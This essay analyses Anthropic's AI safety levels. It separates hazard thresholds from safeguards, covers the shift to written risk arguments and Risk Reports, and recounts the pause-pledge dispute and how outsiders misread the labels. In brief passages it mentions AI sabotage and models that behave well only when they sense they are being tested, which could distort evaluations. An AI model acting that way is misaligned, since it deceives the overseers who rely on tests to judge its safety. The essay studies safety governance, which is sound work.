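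Neither company gave a short name to the safeguards actually in place. The October 2024 redefinition stopped "ASL-3" from referring to a model's hazard, but the term could still mean either the standard a model must meet or the one it does meet.

Engineers who protect industrial control systems, such as those that run power stations and water plants, have names for this distinction. The International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 62443 series grades security from 1 to 4 by the attacker it should withstand, from accidental or casual interference at level 1 to sophisticated attackers with extensive resources at level 4. Part 3-3 of the series, *System security requirements and security levels* (2013), uses those grades in three ways:

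- The *target* level is the one that a part of the plant needs, according to a risk assessment.
- The *capability* level is the one that a product or system can provide when its owner configures it properly, without extra countermeasures.
- The *achieved* level is the one that the installed system actually reaches.

Suppose an operator sets a target of 3 for its pump controls and finds that they have achieved only 2. If the equipment has a capability level of 3, the fault lies in how it was installed or configured, which the operator can fix. If the equipment has a capability level of 2, the operator has to buy better equipment or add protection around it. A single label, such as "a level-3 pump station", could not distinguish these cases. The standard also lets engineers give separate levels to seven areas, including access control, data confidentiality and timely response to events. Anthropic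 makes a similar but simpler division between its deployment and security standards.

The IEC 62443 terms would need changes to work for AI. In the standard, "capability" describes what the defence can do, while in AI policy it usually describes what the dangerous model can do. The standard also has no separate grade for hazard; it accounts for hazard in the risk assessment that sets the target. But the words "target" and "achieved" would fill the gap that Anthropic's redefinition left. Under version 2.2, a model that reached CBRN-3 before the full safeguards were ready could have been described as having a target of ASL-3 and an achieved level of ASL-2 with interim measures. That is longer than "an ASL-3 model", but it makes clear that the full safeguards were not yet in place.

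### Whether people will keep two names apart

Opponents of separate names can reply that the distinction will not last outside the documents. Biosafety offers some support for this. Bickell, a professional in the field, complains in the introductory *Behind the Biohazard Sign* about people who treat biosafety levels and risk groups as the same thing. He explains that laboratories do not always handle a Risk Group 2 bacterium at Level 2. The *Risk Groups Database* from ABSA, a professional association for biosafety, also notes that the two are distinct and that a laboratory must assess the risk before it sets a level. Specialists probably wouldn't keep repeating this if newcomers got it right. If journalists already shorten "the company applied ASL-3 safeguards" to "an ASL-3 model", they may just shorten a second term too.

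These warnings are evidence that people make the mistake, but none measures how often or reports a resulting accident. A laboratory worker who calls HIV "a BSL-3 virus" in conversation can still look up the right containment before starting an experiment. Loose talk does limited damage as long as the people who choose the protections use precise terms. This is less reassuring for AI, where outsiders can't inspect the safeguards and may have only the headline to go on.

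People can correct someone who confuses a model's hazard with its required safeguards only if the two are defined separately somewhere. When the defender of Anthropic's policy called AI R&D-4 an ASL-4 threshold, readers could point to the table to show that it required ASL-3 security. Under version 1.0, someone who called a model ASL-3 because of its abilities and someone who used the term for its safeguards could both have quoted Anthropic in support, so neither could have corrected the other.

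Better names would also make separate labels easier to use. Much of the confusion in both fields comes from parallel numbers, such as Risk Group 3 beside Biosafety Level 3 and AI R&D-4 beside ASL-4. OpenAI's "High" avoids this problem because it doesn't look like the name of a safeguard. A company could use words or letters for hazards and keep numbers for protections, so that people wouldn't assume they match. It also wouldn't need to list every hazard and safeguard each time. Most listeners only need to know where the two don't match, as when a model has a dangerous ability and its safeguards are not ready.

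One drawback of separate names is that they make it easier to change either the hazard rating or the safeguards quietly. In 2023, Anthropic ruled out lowering a model's level on the grounds that competitors' models already posed the same danger. Version 2.0 of its policy added a footnote saying that if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards, since its contribution to the total risk would then be small. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government for regulation. Separate names would let the company reduce the protection without changing the hazard rating, whereas with a single label it would have had to call the model less dangerous or break the link between the number and the measures.

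A critic may see that as a loophole and a defender as honesty about what changed, and both are partly right. Separate names don't stop a company from weakening its safeguards, but they make it harder to present the change as evidence that the model is safer. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic excluded more kinds of insider from the attackers that ASL-3 security has to resist. It left the CBRN-3 threshold unchanged, so anyone comparing the two versions of the policy could see that it had narrowed the safeguards for the same hazard.

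## The case for replacing levels with written risk arguments

WHO stopped matching hazards to numbered containment levels in 2020, and Anthropic took a similar step in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes dangerous capabilities instead of giving them numbers like CBRN-3. In place of a numbered standard, the company asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. It kept this structure through four smaller revisions, up to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. In early November the company was considering another update to preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

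The lowest threshold is close to the old CBRN-3, but it covers only chemical and biological weapons. Once a model reaches it, the developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams have not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights. Anthropic expects this to require restrictions that are hard to jailbreak and some precautions against opportunistic theft, but a developer who could contain the risk in another way would still meet the recommendation.

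Anthropic had been moving this way since October 2024, when it stopped prescribing specific controls for ASL-3 and began describing the outcome its safeguards should achieve. It said safety cases had inspired its new way of assessing models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators in industries such as nuclear power submit them to regulators, who can reject them.

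Version 3.4 has four thresholds. For each one, Anthropic describes what any frontier developer should be able to argue and, separately, what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do.

| Threshold | What a developer should be able to argue | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Known weapons.** The model significantly helps people with basic training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections |
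| **Novel weapons.** The model can replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop new ones | Even well-funded, expert teams are not significantly more likely to do so | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection |
| **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** The system has enough access and ability that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe | The system will not carry out such sabotage | Describe capabilities, tendencies, monitoring and risk in its reports |
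| **Automated research.** AI can replace all of the company's researchers, or doubles the pace of AI progress | No user, insider or AI system is likely to cause a catastrophe | Research stronger security, log all critical development work, test alignment, attack its own safeguards and publish reviewed reports |

"ASL-3" still appears in the second column of safeguards, beside a hazard described in words. In Appendix B, Anthropic says it still uses ASLs for "present levels of risk mitigations", meaning the protections it maintains for existing models, and cites its first Risk Report, from February 2026, as an example. For future capabilities, it considers a fixed list of controls "overly rigid". In Anthropic's own documents, the label now refers to something close to the protections themselves, so saying that a model has ASL-3 protections describes its safeguards, whatever anyone concludes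 about its capabilities.

### Why Anthropic gave up on levels

Anthropic found that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, a situation it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models knew enough biology to pass most of the quick and easy tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. But those tests were not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high either. A large wet-lab trial that the company supported, in which people did real laboratory work, also gave ambiguous results. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

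Precautionary activation already dealt with this problem inside the company, but it did not help with the thresholds' other purpose. Anthropic had hoped to use a model crossing a threshold to persuade governments and other developers to act, but "we can't rule it out" turned out to be a weak argument.

The same ambiguity appeared with the AI research threshold. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to write a case about misalignment. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, because it had promised one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic had thus decided, two weeks before version 3.0, not to wait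 for a finding about the threshold before writing the argument.

Anthropic also doubted it could meet the higher levels alone. RAND, a research organisation, grades the security of model weights, and its top grade, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND calls SL5 "currently not possible" and expects it to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It also had little hope of early government action.

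The two reasons support different changes. Ambiguous tests are a reason to replace levels with written arguments, because a company can explain in writing that a model is probably below a threshold and why the remaining risk is tolerable, while a level has to be a single number. The argument will be no more certain than the tests it cites. If the required safeguards are unachievable, that is a reason to weaken the duty to meet them. A company could keep numbered levels as aspirations, or drop them and still promise to pause whenever it lacks a strong argument. Anthropic changed both at once, which makes it easy to blame the loss of levels for problems that come from the weaker promise.

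### What a Risk Report has to contain

The arguments appear in Risk Reports, which Anthropic has committed to publish every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report. For each model, Anthropic describes the evidence about the model's abilities and behaviour, the protections in place, and how well they work.

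For each threat, Anthropic must then assess the risk that remains after its protections. It must discuss whether it has crossed the relevant threshold and, where applicable, whether it meets the recommended standard. Because these are separate questions, Anthropic can report that a model has crossed a threshold and that its protections fall short of the recommendation. Anthropic hopes that publicising such gaps will help bring about better policy.

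Anthropic must also explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks, and list noteworthy changes to or lapses in its protections since the previous report. If it defends a decision partly by arguing that competitors pose similar dangers, it must describe how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to push for regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a report. If the comparison with competitors plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, must approve it too.

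Outside reviewers must examine a report if it covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated-research threshold, and its public version is too heavily redacted for readers to meaningfully assess its conclusions. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Together they see every section with almost nothing removed, then publish their views on the reasoning and on whether the redactions were justified. At least 200 Anthropic employees also see the full text.

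Reviewers have to judge an argument, which is harder than checking whether a control is switched on. The misalignment part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rests on eight claims. One is that the models very probably don't have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Four narrower claims support it:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
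- Experience with deliberately adversarial training suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The training processes used for these models are somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The company's alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

Together these are supposed to make the problem "very unlikely", which is reasonable if the four kinds of evidence are largely independent. They might not be, because a model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it could distort several of them at once. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. Whether the problem really is "very unlikely" matters a lot, since the company considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed.

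Readers can find this weak point only because Anthropic wrote down its argument instead of just announcing a level. But there is no agreement on how low the risk must be, and the company acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what counts as a good argument. It would prefer that third parties, ideally backed by regulation, decide which arguments are adequate. Until then, Anthropic mostly judges its own arguments.

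### A threshold that no single model has to meet

The nonprofit METR reviewed another part of the August report with access to a private version and extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". A single label would have hidden that METR accepted the company's conclusion about risk but doubted its conclusion about hazard.

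Outsiders can check only some of METR's work. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the many redactions in METR's analysis of the company's research speed made it harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. If he is right, the public will not be able to safely see some of the best evidence for a risk argument.

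On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic disclosed in a share-offering document that it had met the automated-research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying it based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models." A day earlier, Anthropic had published a system card (a report on a model's tests and risks) for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged, with uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold.

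As Zinner points out, a company can cross the threshold without having any one model that does, because one of the two ways to meet it concerns how fast AI is improving. The hazard then lies in a research programme, and a phrase like "an ASL-4 model" would attribute it to the wrong thing.

### What follows from crossing a threshold

Under version 2.2, a hazard finding obliged Anthropic to protect the model or restrict it. Version 3 recommends safeguards for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. A hazard finding now mainly obliges the company to explain itself and to follow its own plan.

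The gap between the plan and the recommendation depends on the threshold. Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet its own recommendations for known weapons and for misaligned AI. It makes no such prediction for novel weapons, where the recommended security is roughly RAND's SL4, one level below what RAND considers impossible today. For automated research, it expects only to lead the industry in reducing risk. The recommendation there would require a developer to show that even its chief executive could not use the models to cause a catastrophe.

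Some duties still depend on a "highly capable" model. Appendix A commits Anthropic to delay development or deployment in two situations:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must be able to argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
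- **Competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make strong arguments for safety, it must match or exceed their overall reduction of risk.

Both conditions are hard to satisfy because Anthropic would need to know a lot about its rivals' unreleased models or safeguards. It admits it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. The most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and some are careless, triggers neither commitment.

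In November, Anthropic found that it had met the automated-research threshold as a company but that its newest released model had not. Anthropic defines "highly capable" as a property of a model that crosses this threshold, so read literally, the finding alone doesn't make external review compulsory. It might bring the Appendix A commitments closer to applying, since these also cover models that Anthropic will "imminently develop". Anthropic could close this gap by tying the duties to the threshold instead of to a model.

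Anthropic also wants its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of safety goals, to put pressure on its staff as the ASLs once did. One of these non-binding goals was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with several months of bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers. This suggests that public goals can still motivate work, at least when they are achievable and don't require delaying a model.

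### The dispute over the pause pledge

Critics object most to losing a tripwire, a finding fixed in advance that forces a company to stop. The opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the company's new position is that it would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

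In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. He thinks this makes future agreements harder to trust, both between companies and with governments. He credits Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to choose between the promise and a product, and he accepts that the original promise may have been a mistake. But he thinks a company with good reasons to abandon a promise still has to accept the consequences of breaking it.

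In a second post under the same main title, Mowshowitz concludes that the new text comes down to trust, because it rests on flexibility and "strong arguments" and Anthropic can change it at any time: "This is a plan of action, not a set of commitments." He also points out that if the industry-wide recommendations describe what it takes to keep risk low, a company that does less is, by its own account, not doing enough. Anthropic would probably agree, since it published the two columns side by side to show this.

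Anthropic mainly defends the change by arguing that one company's pause might make the world less safe. If careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that this situation had not yet arisen. Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thinks specific commitments were the wrong strategy from the start. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and says it would strongly consider doing so even outside the Appendix A scenarios.

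Every company is free to pause, so that freedom does little to answer critics who wanted a duty. The competitive argument is stronger, but it depends on how much a pause would slow the rest of the industry and how much safety research would be lost, and Anthropic has not published estimates of either. The old pledge was also weaker than some critics imply, because version 2.0 had already added an exception for when competitors were less careful. Even so, under that version Anthropic had a duty to pause unless it could justify an exception, and in most cases it no longer has that duty.

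Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, later included the abandoned commitments in a list of Anthropic's actions that he thought were at odds with its stated concern for safety. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including aggressive filters on biology and a delay to its Mythos model, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. These decisions show that the company will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but not whether it would stop if that meant losing its place at the frontier, which is the situation the pledge was for.

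A more relevant case came on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, quotes him as wanting "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and says that no specific incident prompted the decision. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company also paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before newly trained models can help develop their successors.

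Anthropic slowed down within three weeks of disclosing that it had crossed its most serious threshold, although its plan for that threshold does not include a delay. Defenders can fairly say that it acted without a tripwire. But Amodei chose the length of the delay and decides when it ends, and he called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A rival's release could make it much harder to delay again.

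In the same essay, Amodei called a general halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but proposed that governments block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This is close to the rule Anthropic gave up for itself, and it fits the company's argument because a law would also bind its competitors. But a regulator would still have to decide when a model had reached a threshold, and Anthropic had concluded in February that its own tests often could not determine this.

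## Whether the label hides gaps between capability and safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 protections, which no earlier Claude model had, although it had not established that the model needed them. The label was correct because Anthropic's policy had used "ASL-3" only for safeguards since October 2024. Many people still took it as a statement about what the model could do. The ways journalists, forum users and the creators of several prediction markets interpreted the announcement give some idea of whether the label hides a difference between a model's capabilities and its protections.

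### What Anthropic decided about Claude Opus 4

Anthropic planned the stronger safeguards before it knew how Opus 4 would perform. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold for ASL-2 protections, but expected later models to come close to it. It therefore decided to protect its next, most advanced model at the ASL-3 standard even if it had not determined that this was necessary. It wanted the protections ready before it needed them and expected to find faults in them.

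According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), staff tested versions of the model from several points in training, some of them without harmlessness training, and compiled all their scores into one report. A second internal team criticised the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then chose the standard.

In one of the tests, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric (Future of Life Institute, *Human uplift trials*, 2025). The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), a website that summarises each model's system card, the control group scored 25 percent, the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored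 42 percent, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63 percent. The margins were 11 points for the Sonnet 4 group and 13 points for the control and Opus 4 groups.

According to *Claude 4*, a technical primer on the two models, Anthropic's cutoff was 2.8 times the control group's score. The Sonnet 4 group scored 1.70 times the control and the Opus 4 group 2.53 times. Anthropic considered the Opus 4 result close enough to the cutoff that it could not rule out needing ASL-3. With the control group at 25 percent, the cutoff was 70 percent, so the Opus 4 group was 7 points short, well inside its 13-point margin. But the control group's score was just as uncertain. If its true value was 15 percent, the cutoff would fall to 42 percent, which is what the Sonnet 4 group scored. A trial this small can't by itself show that the two models fall on different sides of the cutoff.

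Anthropic had other reasons for treating the two new models differently. Opus 4 did better on tasks about acquiring viruses, and several outside experts who tried to misuse it reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. However, The Stack's *Claude 4* reports that Opus 4 performed about as well as Sonnet 3.7 on automated tests of computational and creative biology, and that both new models made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

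Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3 and released it under ASL-2 on the same day as Opus 4. For Opus 4, it ruled out needing ASL-4 but wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model had passed the threshold that requires ASL-3. The ASL-3 safeguards on Opus 4 therefore either matched its capabilities or exceeded what they required, and the company didn't know which. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

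The system card also shows that Anthropic thought of ASL-3 as something added to the model. The card's results for requests that break Anthropic's usage rules list "Claude Opus 4" and "Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards" in separate rows. The model alone gave harmless responses 98.43 percent of the time, compared with 98.76 percent with the safeguards. The safeguards blocked every harmful response to the biology requests.

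The new protections initially covered less than the CBRN-3 threshold, because the classifiers screened only for biological weapons and not for chemical, radiological or nuclear ones. Starting there was reasonable, since Anthropic considers biological weapons the largest of the four risks, but few people who heard that the model had ASL-3 protections against CBRN misuse would have guessed that the classifiers covered only one of them. Eight days before the release, Anthropic had also narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security must resist.

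### How outsiders read the announcement

In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the freelance journalist Lovely (2025) wrote that Anthropic had announced "Claude 4 Opus reaching ASL-3". He used "reaching" even though he correctly explained in the next sentence that the company had not determined whether the model required ASL-3 protections. He also relayed a TIME report that Opus 4 was the first Anthropic model to trigger those protections, which is closer to what happened.

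Lovely's main complaint depends on what it means to reach ASL-3. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and Lovely argued that it had released Opus 4 without fully doing so. A forum reader was "slightly confused" about the difference between a model that had reached ASL-3 and one that Anthropic treated as if it had, and asked whether the company had technically kept its promise. The promise may not have applied yet if reaching ASL-3 means having the capability, but it did if the phrase means needing or having the protections. An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated and that ASLs now referred to safety measures.

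Specialists also mixed the two senses. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg wrote that Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 protections, and in the next sentence called them a "threshold" for models that can significantly help novices. *AI and Biological Risk*, an article on forecasting dangerous capabilities, describes ASLs as "general capability thresholds" and places a model that reaches CBRN-3 at ASL-3.

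Anthropic's own language made it easy for outsiders to use "ASL" for a model's hazard. The defender of its policy who had called AI R&D-4 an ASL-4 threshold also wrote that Opus 4 was not ASL-4. Half a year later, and more than a year after it had narrowed the term, Anthropic still called CBRN-3 the "ASL-3 capability threshold" in its summary for Claude Opus 4.5.

### Three markets on the same announcement

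People who create prediction markets have to decide what a phrase means, because the decision affects which traders win. Three markets on Manifold, where people bet play money, depended on whether a Claude model was ASL-3, and all three used Anthropic's 2023 definition.

The Manifold market *The first Anthropic-trained AI system to qualify as ASL-3* was about whether the first such model would qualify because of misuse or autonomy. When a trader asked whether the Opus 4 announcement settled the matter, the creator called this "a bit dicey" and answered "not yet", citing Anthropic's statement that it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold. In November 2025 the creator complained that system cards were "fairly confusing around whether models have qualified", but planned to resolve the market based on Opus 4.5 unless someone objected within a day. The quotation offered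 as proof, that Anthropic had "determined ASL-3 safeguards were appropriate", describes a decision about safeguards, while the market was about a model qualifying through its capabilities.

In Manifold's *When will there first be an AI system that qualifies as ASL-3?*, the same creator had provisionally accepted the Opus 4 announcement as disclosing that a system qualified. The rules required a six-month wait in case an older model turned out to have qualified first. None did, and on 24 November the creator resolved the market to "Other", because the listed dates stopped before the quarter in which Opus 4 appeared. That same day, the creator proposed Opus 4.5 as the first qualifying model in the other market. The rules differed somewhat, which may justify the two answers, but a careful reader of the same announcement counted Opus 4 in only one of the markets.

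The third market, Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3*, required an announcement "without hedging". Its creator was about to resolve it to yes because Anthropic had activated the ASL-3 standards. A trader then quoted Anthropic's statement that it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold, and the creator decided to wait for a final determination. With the question still open, traders put the chance of a yes at 89 percent.

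These markets were small, and part of the trouble arose because Anthropic redefined the term after people had written questions about it. Separate names for capability levels and safeguards help avoid this problem. Metaculus' *Date that Anthropic reports an AI reached CBRN level 4* (2025), which opened a month after the Opus 4 release, concerns a named capability level, so turning on extra safeguards would not resolve it. A later question, which FutureSearch's *Anthropic ASL-4 determination by May 2027* analyses, accepts either a statement that a model crosses one of the next thresholds or the activation of equivalent safeguards. That makes it easier to resolve, but a "yes" alone doesn't show which of the two happened.

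### Findings and safeguards since Opus 4

The table below covers only chemical and biological risk. It is based on Anthropic's published summaries of its system cards from Opus 4 to Claude Haiku 5.5 in October 2026, so it ends just before Claude Mythos 5.2. For models since April 2026, the summaries call the thresholds for known and novel weapons CB-1 and CB-2. The last column marks where calling the model only "ASL-3" (or "ASL-2") would mislead.

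| Models | Capability finding | Safeguards applied | Would one label mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 (May to September 2025) | CBRN-3 neither established nor ruled out | ASL-3 standard | **Yes:** it suggests a finding that Anthropic had not made |
| Sonnet 4, Haiku 4.5 (May and October 2025) | Does not need ASL-3 | ASL-2 standard | No |
| Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 (November 2025 to February 2026) | Below CBRN-4 | ASL-3 standard | **Yes:** the finding concerned the next threshold up |
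| Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | CB-1 risks apply; Opus 4.7 is below CB-2 | At least as strong as earlier ASL-3 protections; Mythos Preview for selected partners only | **Yes:** it hides who has access |
| Sonnet 5 (June 2026) | Anthropic thinks it can give CB-1 help | Matching safeguards, including real-time classifiers | No |
| Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 (May to October 2026) | Treated as CB-1, below CB-2 | ASL-3 protections | **Yes:** "treated as" is not a finding |
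| Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 (June to September 2026) | Treated as CB-1, below CB-2 | Weapons classifiers, plus limits on biology research that has both harmless and harmful uses | **Yes:** it hides the extra limits |
| Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 (June and September 2026) | Same underlying models as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | Vetted users only, with fewer limits on biology | **Yes:** it hides the difference from Fable |

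In most of the misleading entries, the label is only mildly misleading, because it makes Anthropic sound more certain about a model's capabilities than it was. In September 2026, sixteen months after Opus 4's release and after the company had retired that model, Anthropic still found it "difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes" the lower threshold.

No row shows a model that Anthropic had found to be above a threshold and that lacked the safeguards its policy called for. This weakens the complaint about the label, since the most worrying kind of gap does not appear. But Anthropic supplied the information in both columns, so the table would look the same if the company had underestimated a model or if attackers had bypassed a classifier unnoticed.

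Two models can also have the same capability finding and still need different safeguards. Anthropic treats both Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 but not CB-2. It estimated that Opus 5.5 was much better at the kind of work needed to develop new weapons, so it gave that model the broader limits on biology research and gave Sonnet 5.5 the narrower protections of Opus 5. Opus 5.5 is closer to the CB-2 threshold, and Anthropic strengthened its safeguards without waiting for it to reach CB-2. A hazard class with only two named levels can't show this difference, so someone who knows that both models are CB-1 would still have to ask about their safeguards.

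Anthropic's wording has changed along with its policy. In 2025 it released models "under the ASL-3 Standard", which names the safeguards. For several models between April and June 2026, it wrote that it would deploy them "under CB-1 capabilities", which names the hazard instead. Since Opus 5 in July, it has mostly stated both in one sentence, for example that it deployed the model with ASL-3 protections, treating it as having CB-1 capabilities. This wording is nearly as short as the label alone and leaves little room for the confusion that arose over Opus 4.

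### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the clearest case of one hazard class with two levels of protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, calls them two configurations of one large language model. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 is available only to vetted users, and its safeguards allow more work in those fields. Anthropic tested for dangerous capabilities on the Mythos configuration so that the extra safeguards would not affect the results, and applied the findings to both.

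Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the two models as having "different levels of safeguards", yet the Transparency Hub lists both as having "ASL-3 protections" and CB-1 capabilities. With Opus 4, people misread a label for protections as a finding about capability. Here, even people who know that the label refers to protections could be misled, because it covers two different sets of them. Both models can be called "an ASL-3 model" or "a CB-1 model", so a biologist can't tell from either phrase whether the model will help with an experiment on a dangerous virus.

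Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) calls Mythos 5.1 the "more restricted" model because few people can use it, while TechSpot reports that it has fewer restrictions because it blocks less. Both short descriptions are right, but a reader who saw only one could easily get the wrong idea of which version is more tightly controlled.

The names Fable and Mythos do not identify every combination of model and safeguards either. When Anthropic released the earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June, it planned to give selected researchers a version of Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards but not the biology and chemistry ones, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In Anthropic's apps, a request that sets off Fable 5's classifiers goes to the most recent Opus model, and the user gets a notice. IntuitionLabs' *Claude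 Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), written for life-science researchers, describes the same fallback from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5 and recommends that laboratories record which model answered. So someone using Fable 5.1 for biology may get some answers from a different model with different capabilities.

Mythos 5.1 may still be well protected. Vetting users may reduce the risk of misuse as much as an extra classifier would, and a cybersecurity firm can't do its job with a model that refuses to discuss attacks. But judging whether the two arrangements are equally safe requires comparing a classifier with a vetting process, and the shared label hides the need for that comparison.

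### Whether the system cards are enough

Defenders of the label can reply that Anthropic publishes both facts. The Opus 4 announcement said the company had not yet determined whether the model was above the threshold, so nobody who reads that sentence can reasonably think Anthropic had found that it was. In the third market, the creator changed course as soon as a trader quoted the sentence. On this view, the label hides a gap only from people who read no further, and a better label wouldn't help them much.

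This is partly right. The qualification was prominent, and most of the people quoted above had seen it. But they lacked agreed words for it, and several still disagreed about what it implied. Lovely used "reaching" next to an accurate account of the company's doubts, and one person settled two markets differently on the same facts.

The published summaries are also less consistent than the reply assumes. In the June 2026 entry for Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that the underlying model's capabilities in areas like cybersecurity and biology "exceed the safety thresholds we set for ourselves". In July and again in September, it found it hard to say whether any model passed the lower weapons threshold. Its descriptions of safeguards are also inconsistent. In the entry for Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it applied the same expanded biology safeguards as for Mythos 5, but also described Mythos 5.1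 as the configuration without the additional biology safeguards. In the entry for Opus 5.5, it attributed the expanded safeguards to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. This last version is probably the intended one, but a reader has to compare several entries to work that out.

The cards are also long. The one for Opus 4 runs to more than 120 pages, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, puts the later card at over 200. Few customers or legislators will read that much to find out what a label means. The Transparency Hub is a sensible answer to this problem, so its inconsistencies matter more than they would in an appendix.

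People who wrongly thought that Anthropic had found Opus 4 dangerous overestimated what the company knew, but the protections they expected were mostly in place. Confusing a model's hazard with its safeguards would do more harm if a model crossed a threshold before its safeguards were ready, because people who heard "ASL-3" might assume that the safeguards were finished. The table includes no such case, so this more serious harm is only a prediction.

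### A test of what readers infer

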